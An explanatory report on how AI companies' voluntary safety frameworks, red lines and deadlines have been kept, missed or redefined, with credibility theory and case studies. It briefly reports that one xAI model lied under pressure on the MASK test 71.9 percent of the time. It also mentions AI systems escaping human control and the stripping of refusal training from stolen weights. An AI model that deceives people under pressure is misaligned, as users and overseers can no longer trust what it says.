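# What Happens to Credibility When AI Safety Red Lines and Deadlines Pass Unmet

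## What was promised, by whom, and what counts as failure

Since 2023, governments, campaigners and the companies that build the most capable AI systems have announced limits on AI development: levels of danger at which work must stop, dates by which rules must exist, and conditions under which everyone should pause. These limits are meant to prevent severe harms, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, or AI systems that escape human control. Most of the announcements were not backed by law, so they depend on credibility. Credibility here means how likely others think it is that whoever made a promise will keep it when that means giving something up.

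The broadest term for such a limit is a red line, meaning a use, behaviour or capability of AI that someone has declared off limits. The field's favourite example is biological weapons. A red line on use forbids people to use an AI system to design a pathogen. A red line on behaviour binds the developer. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of a system that must refuse all help with such weapons, whatever the user tries. A red line on capability goes further and forbids building a model that could give such help. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, the record of an expert meeting in December 2025, covers all three.

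### Who promised what

A company usually makes promises about its own models in a safety framework, a published document that sets out thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks. Most frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company says it will act. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, originally proposed such frameworks.

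Companies also made pledges to governments. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, list the seven that gave voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promised to test each major new model for, among other things, ways it could make biological weapons easier to obtain. The text sets no threshold and no point at which a company must stop, so a company could find something alarming, report it, release the model anyway and still have kept its word. In May 2024, sixteen companies made a pledge at a summit in Seoul that included a promise to stop and a due date; AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces it in full.

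Governments set dates for themselves too. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, including for AI help with biological weapons, and aimed to have proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) says the countries "set the ambition" of doing this, which is softer than a promise, and no government could have delivered the result alone.

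A pause call is a public demand that AI development stop for a time or until conditions are met. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's open letter (2023), which asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Most of its signatories did not control any training runs. Similarly, the Global Call for AI Red Lines (September 2025) asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, but its backers cannot reach one on their behalf. If such a date passes with nothing done, nobody has broken a promise, because the people who could have acted never made one, though the campaigners may still look weaker.

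### How an if-then commitment works

Most company frameworks rest on the if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place or stop". Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, uses biological and chemical weapons as his one extended example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

Few people have the expertise to make a weapon that could kill on the scale of a pandemic, and very few of them want to. The threat is that an AI model could stand in for an expert adviser, answering questions and looking at photographs of work in progress, for anybody with access to it. Specifying the threat matters because it identifies which ability to worry about. Plenty of harmless software contains knowledge of biology, so the concern is whether a model can coach a novice through the practical steps.

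Next the company sets a threshold. Karnofsky's version is a model that gives a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that "substantial" mean more than 10 percent, and pictures someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Company wordings are looser, and they differ enough that the same model could cross one company's line but not another's. In the frameworks that METR compared, Anthropic's line was a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. OpenAI's was a model that gave novices "meaningful" help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Magic, a coding start-up, described a non-expert who can synthesise a viable pandemic agent.

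The next step, testing the model, is the weak point. The decisive experiment would give novices a laboratory and ask them to make and release the weapon, half of them with the model's help and half without, but nobody can run it. Developers can substitute laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen, which are slow and expensive, or sets of biology questions, which are quick. The quick tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be much use to a terrorist, but a model that does well may or may not be dangerous. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. The company had also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more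 powerful models are released before they finish.

The company needs two safeguards against this threat. First, it must release the model only in a form from which a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice. A red team (testers who play the attacker) can check this by trying. Second, it must store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them. Anyone who has the weights can remove the training that makes the model refuse, so the first safeguard gives little protection without the second.

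The pause clause requires the company to stop if either safeguard is missing. In the Carnegie Endowment version, the developer should not release such a model, or even keep a copy of it, until the safeguards exist. In practice, this means halting development when tests show that the threshold is close. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) is slightly less strict. Under that version, a company that cannot prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even internally, and a company that cannot secure the weights must protect them as well as it can and build no more models with that ability in the meantime. Of the twelve frameworks METR examined in 2025, nine contained conditions for halting release and eight contained conditions for halting development.

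### Why the promises were voluntary

In 2023 nobody knew how to write a law of this kind, because the tests it would depend on barely existed. METR argued that companies could draft policies quickly, try them out and correct them, and that regulators could later adopt the practices that worked and hire the people who had run them. The format was also politically attractive, because people who expected dangerous models within two years and people who expected none for decades could both accept a promise that took effect only if such models appeared.

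Hardly anyone presented voluntary commitments as enough. METR expected them to be insufficient, and soon edited its proposal to make clear it was no substitute for regulation. The companies that signed the White House text meant it to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, reported that the administration was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of the think tank called the pledges a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules. In September 2024, Karnofsky sketched a timetable in which formal standards and outside audits would gain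 weight after one to two years, and regulation would be possible from about 2026.

Anthropic hoped that its policy would force it to build safeguards in time, that rivals would copy the policy, and that the moment a model reached a threshold would provide evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act together. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt broadly similar frameworks within months, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. But that persuasive moment did not come because, as the tests already suggest, a company cannot convincingly warn others when it is unsure whether its own model has passed the threshold.

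The founders of the idea were less united about the pause clause than they appeared. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy, maintains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that fear of embarrassment would be enough to make companies work on safeguards. But in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an early statement for the British government's safety agenda, Anthropic had called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable thing in the policy, so readers had good reason to consider it central.

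### What can happen to a promise

Suppose a company promises to publish a safety framework by a certain date. In the framework, it promises not to sell any model that can coach a novice through making a biological weapon until two safeguards are working.

| Outcome | What the company does, or what happens to it |
| --- | --- |
| Kept | A model reaches the threshold, and the company holds it back until both safeguards work. |
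| Kept late | The framework appears, complete, four months after the date. |
| Missed in silence | The date passes, or the model goes on sale unprotected, and the company does not mention it. |
| Loosened in the open | The company announces, with reasons, that it will now require weaker protection of the weights. |
| Redefined | The company changes the test or the meaning of "novice", and the same model no longer counts as over the threshold. |
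| Made conditional on rivals | The company will hold the model back only while no competitor sells an equally capable one without safeguards. |
| Overtaken by events | A law takes the promise's place, or someone else publishes the weights of a comparable model and locking up one's own protects nobody. |

A conditional promise belongs in none of these rows until its condition is met. A company with no model near the threshold has not yet had to act on its pause clause, so the clause does not count as kept.

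Redefinition is the hardest outcome to spot because it can look like a routine update. OpenAI measured how much a model helped novices compared with the tools available in 2021. A company could leave its promise to stop unchanged but move that baseline forward to last year's chatbots. A new model would then seem to add much less, and would no longer meet a threshold that it had passed under the old wording.

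METR recommended from the start that companies include in their safety promises what amounts to a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards, or not pause, because of what rivals do. The worry was that careful developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. METR said a company using the clause should first have exhausted other ways of reducing the danger, and should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. A company that openly invokes an existing clause on those terms is keeping its promise as written, but one that adds the clause after a rival has pulled ahead has changed the promise.

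"Overtaken by events" also deserves suspicion, since anyone who misses a deadline can find events to blame. It fits the White House pledges well, because their text included an end point, but fits poorly when the maker lost interest while the promised act was still possible and useful.

### When a revision is also a breach

All twelve frameworks in the 2025 comparison provide for their own revision. The companies at Seoul also said their approaches "may evolve", provided they gave their reasons in public. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and the company writes that it always intended the policy to be a living document. There are legitimate reasons to revise, since a safeguard that looked sensible in 2023 may turn out to take effort that would reduce more risk elsewhere.

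A company that says "we will stop if a model can do X" and also "we may change this policy" has promised to stop only if it doesn't change the policy first. If it rewrites its threshold on Monday and releases the model on Tuesday, it complies fully with the policy in force on Tuesday. Whether a company has complied with the current text, or changed it, is therefore only weak evidence of whether it kept its promise.

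Karnofsky responds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that each change should be judged on its merits, without presuming that change is bad in itself. He grants that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself not to change course, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thinks that concession decides the matter. In his view, if outsiders relied on the stronger reading and the company gained from that reliance, then having reserved the right to revise does not remove its obligation to them, even where the revision is wise.

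Mowshowitz has the stronger argument on whether a promise was broken, because a promise includes what its maker knowingly lets others count on. Karnofsky's point is about whether breaking it was right. Both would rather see a company change its policy early and openly than at the last moment before a release. Outsiders can check whether the change came before or after a model approached the threshold, whether the company published the old and new wording side by side with reasons, and what its staff had been telling people before the change.

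Some participants in The Future Society's meeting proposed that regulators hold companies to their own frameworks. Regulators would need a fixed version of each framework to do this. Under another suggestion from the meeting, developers would provide one by lodging their commitments in tamper-proof form before releasing a model.

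## How a broken promise changes what others believe

When a company loosens a safety pledge, outsiders have to guess why. Perhaps it never intended to keep the pledge, or perhaps any company in its position would have given way. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of guesswork since the 1950s, mainly in wage bargaining, economic policy and nuclear deterrence.

### Why a believable promise needs a cost

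The theory began with *An Essay on Bargaining* by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), which imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but hopes to get it for $16,000. The seller knows this, so the buyer gains nothing by insisting on $16,000. The buyer can gain bargaining power by giving up the freedom to pay more, through a binding bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to them, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

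Few people can arrange such a bet, so they usually stake their reputation instead. A union that announces its wage demand in public will look weak in later negotiations if it gives way, and the employer knows it. Schelling stressed that this works only if outsiders can see both the original position and the final outcome. He also noted that the seller could undo the bet by finding the third party and paying for the buyer's release. A company that writes its own safety framework can escape its commitment more easily, because it can release itself.

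Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Trager notes in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* that between adversaries, threats of this kind sometimes cannot change the other side's mind at all. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a government to make its threats more credible. It can sink costs by incurring them up front, for example by mobilising troops, or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it does not follow through. An AI company sinks costs when it builds expensive protection for its weights before any model needs it. A published pause clause only ties the company's hands, and how firmly it does so depends on how far others are prepared to punish the company for backing out.

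Even a sincere promise can fail. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why, in the case of governments. Suppose a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and announces that it will never pay for levees there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But once houses stand on the plain, the government's best choice is to protect them. Everyone can foresee this, so people build, and the government pays for the levees.

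In the general version, the public makes a choice, x₁, in the first period, based partly on the policy, π₂, that it expects in the second. By the second period, x₁ is fixed, so a government that picks the best available π₂ ignores how expectations of π₂ influenced x₁. Unless that influence was zero or had no effect on welfare, the result is worse than if the government had been able to bind itself at the start. Economists call this time inconsistency. It does not depend on bad faith, since the government in the model has stable goals that everyone shares. Kydland and Prescott concluded that fixed rules, such as a law against building on a flood plain, do better than deciding each case on its merits.

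A pause clause has the same structure. A company gives up little by publishing one, and doing so may reassure legislators or encourage rivals to adopt something similar. By the time a model approaches the threshold, the company already has those benefits, and only the drawbacks of stopping remain. So a company could make the promise sincerely and later find what it considers good reasons to withdraw it, as Anthropic did in 2026.

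### Who punishes a broken promise

If a promise is only as strong as the expected punishment for breaking it, someone has to impose that punishment, and in international politics the main candidate is the leader's own public. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance between two leaders, each of whom can escalate, back down or attack at any point. Backing down carries an audience cost, a political penalty that grows as the public confrontation continues. A bluffer would want to back down early, so continued escalation gives the other side evidence that a leader is not bluffing. The same penalty can also stop a leader from backing down even if they would originally have preferred to.

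Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested this with survey experiments. Respondents read about hypothetical crises, and Tomz compared their reactions to a leader who made a threat and dropped it with their reactions to one who never made a threat. Audience costs appeared under a wide range of conditions and grew with the level of escalation. However, as Trager points out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, the experiments did not compare audience costs with the political costs of going to war, so a leader might still lose less approval by backing down than by fighting.

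Real crises offer much weaker support. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) examines crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and finds hardly any in which audience costs mattered much. Publics cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched what the leader had said. No public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Leaders also avoided making clear threats. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) argues that governments generally avoid binding themselves because they fear being dragged into the wrong war.

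AI companies seem to have behaved similarly, since every framework METR compared allowed for revision. Snyder and Borghard's result also suggests that the people who punish a company for dropping a pause clause will mainly be those who wanted the pause. Customers who never wanted one have little reason to punish the company for inconsistency.

### Why the excuse matters as much as the act

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much a loosened pledge should change an observer's mind. In an invented example, an observer is 70 percent sure that a company is committed, meaning it would stop even if stopping did it real harm. The observer thinks a committed company would have a 20 percent chance of loosening its pledge, and any other company an 80 percent chance.

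Now picture 100 companies that look like this one. Seventy are committed, and 14 of them loosen. Thirty are not, and 24 of them loosen. Of the 38 companies that loosen, only 14 are committed, so on seeing a loosening the observer's confidence should fall from 70 percent to about 37 percent. As a formula:

P(committed, given a loosening) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37

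If outside pressure were instead so strong that even a committed company would loosen with probability 0.6, then 42 of the committed companies would loosen, alongside the same 24 others, and confidence would fall only to 42/66, or about 64 percent. The company does the same thing in both cases, but the drop in confidence depends on how much more likely an uncommitted company is to loosen than a committed one. If both kinds were equally likely to loosen, confidence would not change.

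Schelling wrote that anyone who concedes needs an "excuse", preferably a reinterpretation of the original commitment that the other side finds persuasive. Snyder and Borghard list some that governments have used: the opponent's action was not the kind the threat covered, the opponent conceded something else, or a minor gesture such as an Olympic boycott fulfilled the threat. Vague wording makes such excuses easier to find. Companies that promise to act when a model gives "meaningful" help to novices can later argue that the help was not meaningful.

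But an uncommitted company has just as much reason to plead outside pressure, so a sensible observer discounts the plea.

| What the observer thinks | Chance a committed company loosens | Chance any other company loosens | Confidence after a loosening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| There was no special pressure | 0.2 | 0.8 | 37% |
| The pressure was real | 0.6 | 0.8 | 64% |
| There is an even chance that the pressure was real | 0.4 | 0.8 | 54% |
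| The pressure was real and moved nearly every uncommitted company too | 0.6 | 0.95 | 60% |

If the company loosens its commitment a second time with an equally good excuse, the observer's confidence falls further, from 64 to 57 percent. Two loosenings without any excuse would leave it at 13 percent. A company that holds firm under the pressure in the last row should raise the observer's confidence to about 95 percent, because hardly any uncommitted company would have done so.

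### Do reputations for backing down exist?

The calculation assumes that people judge character from past behaviour. Some political scientists doubt that governments do this in a crisis. Jonathan Mercer argued that leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to circumstances, which amounts to always accepting the excuse. Daryl Press studied Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American policymakers during the Cold War, and found no evidence that they predicted an opponent's behaviour from its record of backing down. Both groups instead looked at its military power and how much it had at stake.

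Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that these studies looked for evidence in the wrong place. When a country retreats, officials elsewhere infer how little it cares about the issue. By the time the next crisis begins, that inference is already part of how they see the country's interests, so they have no need to mention the earlier retreat. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight over a colonial possession. A researcher who read only the records from after the invasion would miss this reasoning. Britain's reputation affected Argentina's decision, although it was a poor guide to what Britain would do, since Britain did fight.

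To test the idea more widely, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a dataset of 2,332 military incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and treated that reputation as fading over ten years. A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for a decade, even after they controlled for how many disputes each country got into. When they left out the country that had won the concession, the increase was still about 60 percent, so other countries were drawing conclusions too. A change of leader did not erase the effect.

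The effect depended heavily on the subject of the dispute. Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, while yielding over something else had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. This evidence is observational, and countries that yield may be weak in ways the data do not capture, although the result held after controlling for military capability and in comparisons within the same pair of countries. It is still better evidence than the lack of remarks about the past in crisis records. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* reports that scholars increasingly agree that international reputations exist. The doubters' best remaining point is that reputations are narrower than Cold War strategists assumed.

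### The Syrian red line

The most famous recent case is President Barack Obama's 2012 warning that the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war was "a red line". A year later a sarin attack on a suburb of Damascus killed 1,400 people, and the White House blamed the Syrian government. *The President Blinked* (Taddonio, 2015) recounts how Obama ordered the Pentagon to prepare an attack. He then asked Congress for a vote, and finally held back when Russia offered to oversee the removal of Syria's chemical weapons.

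In testimony to a House committee during the crisis, Biddle (2013) accepted that backing down had important drawbacks but thought it the least bad course. He wished the government had never issued a threat it had no interest in enforcing, and doubted that limited airstrikes would save its credibility anyway. Ten years later, an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft (2023) argued that no ally had lost faith in American promises. A sceptic writing in War on the Rocks added that Vladimir Putin had considered the decision to back down prudent and did not think Obama weak. The historian Hal Brands, quoted in a rebuttal in The American Conservative, thought the impression of wavering surely did some harm, but admitted that its effect on allies and adversaries was hard to specify.

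Syria is a famous case but a poor test of the theory. Neither side can show what would have happened if Obama had ordered the strikes. Much of the argument concerns Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory in 2014, which involved a different adversary, region and issue. Given Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results, we should expect only a weak effect there, so failing to find one is weak evidence on whether reputations matter. Obama also had a good excuse, because he could present the Russian plan as achieving by agreement part of what the threat was for.

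### What happened to companies that missed climate targets

Corporate climate pledges are a closer parallel to AI safety frameworks, because companies make them voluntarily and mostly report on themselves. The Finnish airline Finnair had an emissions target for 2020. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), its financial statements that year did not mention the target, and the company had set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

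In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu found that this was common. They studied 1,041 companies that had reported targets ending in 2020 to CDP, the largest collector of corporate climate data. Each target had to run for more than three years and cover at least 80 percent of the company's direct emissions or of those from its purchased energy. They classed a target as vanished if the company had not met it and stopped reporting on it before the final results were due.

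| Outcome | Companies | Issued a press release about the outcome | Received news coverage of the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Met | 633 (60.8%) | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 (8.5%) | 0 | 3 |
| Vanished | 320 (30.7%) | 0 | 0 |

Companies had replaced some of the vanished targets with more ambitious ones. But of the companies whose results the researchers could calculate from disclosed emissions, 63 percent would have missed their original targets. Even among the companies that openly failed, only 26 acknowledged it in their sustainability reports.

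The researchers found no significant reaction in share prices or trading volumes over three days around the release of the results. They also compared how media sentiment, environmental ratings and shareholder proposals changed at companies that failed and companies that succeeded, and again found no significant penalty for failing. With only 88 failures, they could have missed a small effect. By contrast, announcing the targets had significantly improved companies' media sentiment and environmental ratings. Companies that set targets later tended to have worse environmental records, which would make sense if they had noticed that companies weren't penalized for failing.

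The three failures that reached the news were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, all of which had admitted them. In the days around the coverage, FedEx shares fell about 4 percent and Kraft Heinz shares about 6 percent relative to expectations, and both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases prove little, but they fit the belief-updating example, in which loosening a commitment can change an observer's beliefs only if the observer sees it. They also suggest an unpleasant incentive to keep quiet about failure, since the companies that admitted it fared worse than those that didn't.

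### Where AI companies differ

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and journalists and campaigners follow them closely, so people are more likely to notice a dropped pledge than an airline's dropped emissions target. In the climate study, companies with more media coverage of their emissions met more of their targets and dropped fewer. But attention helps less when results are harder to measure than tonnes of emissions. Whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon is a matter of judgement, and much of the evidence comes from the company's own tests.

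Investors are even less likely to penalize a broken AI safety promise than they were to penalize a missed emissions target, because loosening a pause clause may let a company sell a better model sooner, while missing an emissions target does little for its sales. Any penalty will have to come from employees, customers, governments or other companies.

The figures from international disputes do not apply to AI companies either. Other countries challenge a country that yields because they hope to extract more from it, whereas rivals have nothing to extract from a company that drops a pause clause, though they may have less reason to hold back themselves. Alliances are a better comparison because they also involve keeping one's word when doing so requires sacrifice. In a War on the Rocks article, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research showing that countries that honour their alliance commitments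 attract more partners, and get better terms from them, than countries that do not.

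## Company deadlines that were missed or met late

The Seoul pledge of May 2024 is one of the easiest AI safety promises to check, because it named a document and a date. Its sixteen original signatories promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. AGORA's copy of the pledge lists all sixteen. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

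The signatories also agreed on what a framework should contain. A company had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how it had chosen them and give specific examples. It had to describe its safeguards and what it would do if a model crossed a threshold anyway. In the extreme case, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It also had to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in checking this.

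Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* quoted the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the agreement a world first. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it. The companies' record since the previous summit, in November 2023, already gave some reason for doubt. Four major developers had agreed there to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but by late April 2024, according to Politico, three had not yet done so.

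### Who published

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already met the main commitment when they signed, because they had frameworks in place. The other thirteen signatories had to write new ones. In March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, METR listed frameworks from seven of them: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI, although xAI's was only a draft. METR's full list had twelve companies because it also included Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original sixteen signatories. A footnote said that IBM and Samsung had published "similar documents". METR listed nothing from Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.

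The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the signatories nine days after the deadline and was harsher. It concluded that ten of the sixteen had failed to fulfil every component of the pledge. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The two counts differ mainly because METR recorded whether a document existed, while The Midas Project judged what was in it.

METR's comparison of the contents gives some support to the harsher view. Only six of the original signatories had published conditions for halting both the release and the development of a model: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The Midas Project still counted Meta among the failures. Its grades are one advocacy group's judgement, but some companies had clearly published a document under the right title without delivering what they agreed to in Seoul.

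The companies that missed the deadline had made little progress by 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covered seven of the sixteen companies and used evidence up to 3 June, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework almost sixteen months after the deadline. Z.ai's chief executive had meanwhile signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which would require far more of the industry than publishing a framework.

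Responding to the index as a whole, Mistral argued in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute's approach penalised open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. That objection to the index may be fair, but it does not explain the missing framework, because Mistral was already releasing open models when it signed in Seoul.

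| Original signatories | By March 2025 | Latest position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Published before the Seoul summit | Published and since updated |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | Published | On METR's list in December 2025 |
| xAI | Draft only | Full version in August 2025 |
| IBM, Samsung | "Similar documents" | Not on METR's list in December 2025 |
| Mistral, Zhipu (Z.ai) | Nothing listed | Nothing published by June 2026 |
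| Inflection, Technology Innovation Institute | Nothing listed | Not on METR's list in December 2025 |

### xAI's missed date

Elon Musk's company xAI published its draft framework on the day of the deadline. xAI (2025) expected the framework to apply only to "future models not currently in development", which excluded both the Grok models already on sale and those xAI was building. The thresholds were placeholders. On a test of practical virology skills, for example, the limit was "X% (e.g. 15%)", but the best AI models of January 2025 already scored 35.4 percent. For three other tests, xAI quoted an AI model's score that was above the example limit. If xAI had adopted its example limits, it could have released an ordinary model of the time only if safeguards lowered the model's scores.

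xAI planned to publish an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May 2025. xAI reissued the draft on 20 February with the same sentence, so a generous reader might have waited until 20 May. Neither date produced a new version. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported the missed deadline on 13 May, after The Midas Project had pointed it out. xAI had not acknowledged it.

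In July xAI released Grok 4, then its most advanced model, without a safety report. The company did not answer when Beatrice Nolan of Fortune asked whether one existed. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, cited a post on X in which Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". That month, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) still urged xAI to strengthen its "current draft".

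xAI published the full framework on 20 August, 102 days after the first due date. It was an improvement because it no longer applied only to future models and it set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI had given the same limit on lying as an example in February. The virology test and the other public tests of dangerous knowledge still had no limits, though xAI planned to add more.

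xAI released a model above the limit on lying about a week later. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on The Midas Project's tracking, reports that Grok Code Fast 1 scored 71.9 percent on MASK. xAI's explanation was that the model was designed for coding, so the threshold did not apply. The framework contained no such exception. xAI therefore kept its promise to publish late, and then redefined one of the two numbers in the document almost at once.

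### Scoring the White House commitments

xAI never signed the commitments that the White House collected from July 2023 onwards, but sixteen other companies eventually did. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to find out what they had done about them. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One indicator was whether the company had a programme to detect insider threats, and another was whether it reported its models' limitations.

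A company scored a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 76.7 percent. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13.3 percent.

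The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in its summary and 22.9 percent in its results, but its company scores are consistent only with the lower figure. Companies also did badly at rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34.4 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. Labelling AI-generated images and sound had the highest average, 92.2 percent, partly because companies without models that generate them received the points automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 83.9 percent.

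These scores measure only public evidence of compliance. Just one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, so a company that scored zero may have done the work without disclosing it. Companies can have good reasons not to disclose how they secure model weights, though the researchers point out that some did disclose their general practices. The scoring could also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

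The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, since it has no measure of what companies would have done without them. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledge as well as the companies. The White House set up no way to monitor progress, and some of the wording, such as "advance privacy", was too vague to test. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been met, and suggest that companies report on their progress after six months.

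### Model reports that came late or not at all

The study's evidence ends just before several companies fell short of one of the clearer White House commitments. Signatories had promised to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limits and the safety tests the company had run. The industry calls these reports system cards or model cards.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and described it as its most capable model yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found that it still had no model card on 9 April. Google DeepMind told them that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not answer when asked whether British or American government evaluators had examined the model. Google published a short card later that month. Earlier that year, OpenAI had published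 the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch.

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model for software developers, without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get one. Google had accepted that it owed a report and asked for more time, but OpenAI denied owing one. The July 2023 commitments gave some support to OpenAI's position, since they covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier, and OpenAI already sold stronger reasoning models. However, this leaves each company to decide which of its models count, and outsiders would need the missing report to check that decision.

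A late report still has some value to researchers and to businesses choosing a model. But it can't serve one of its most important purposes, letting outsiders object before millions of people are using the model.

### OpenAI's computing pledge

Outsiders could see that a model card was missing, but they couldn't see whether OpenAI was keeping its promise about computing power. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over four years.

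The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Leike that the company had a lot more to do on safety and was committed to doing it, but he did not address the 20 percent.

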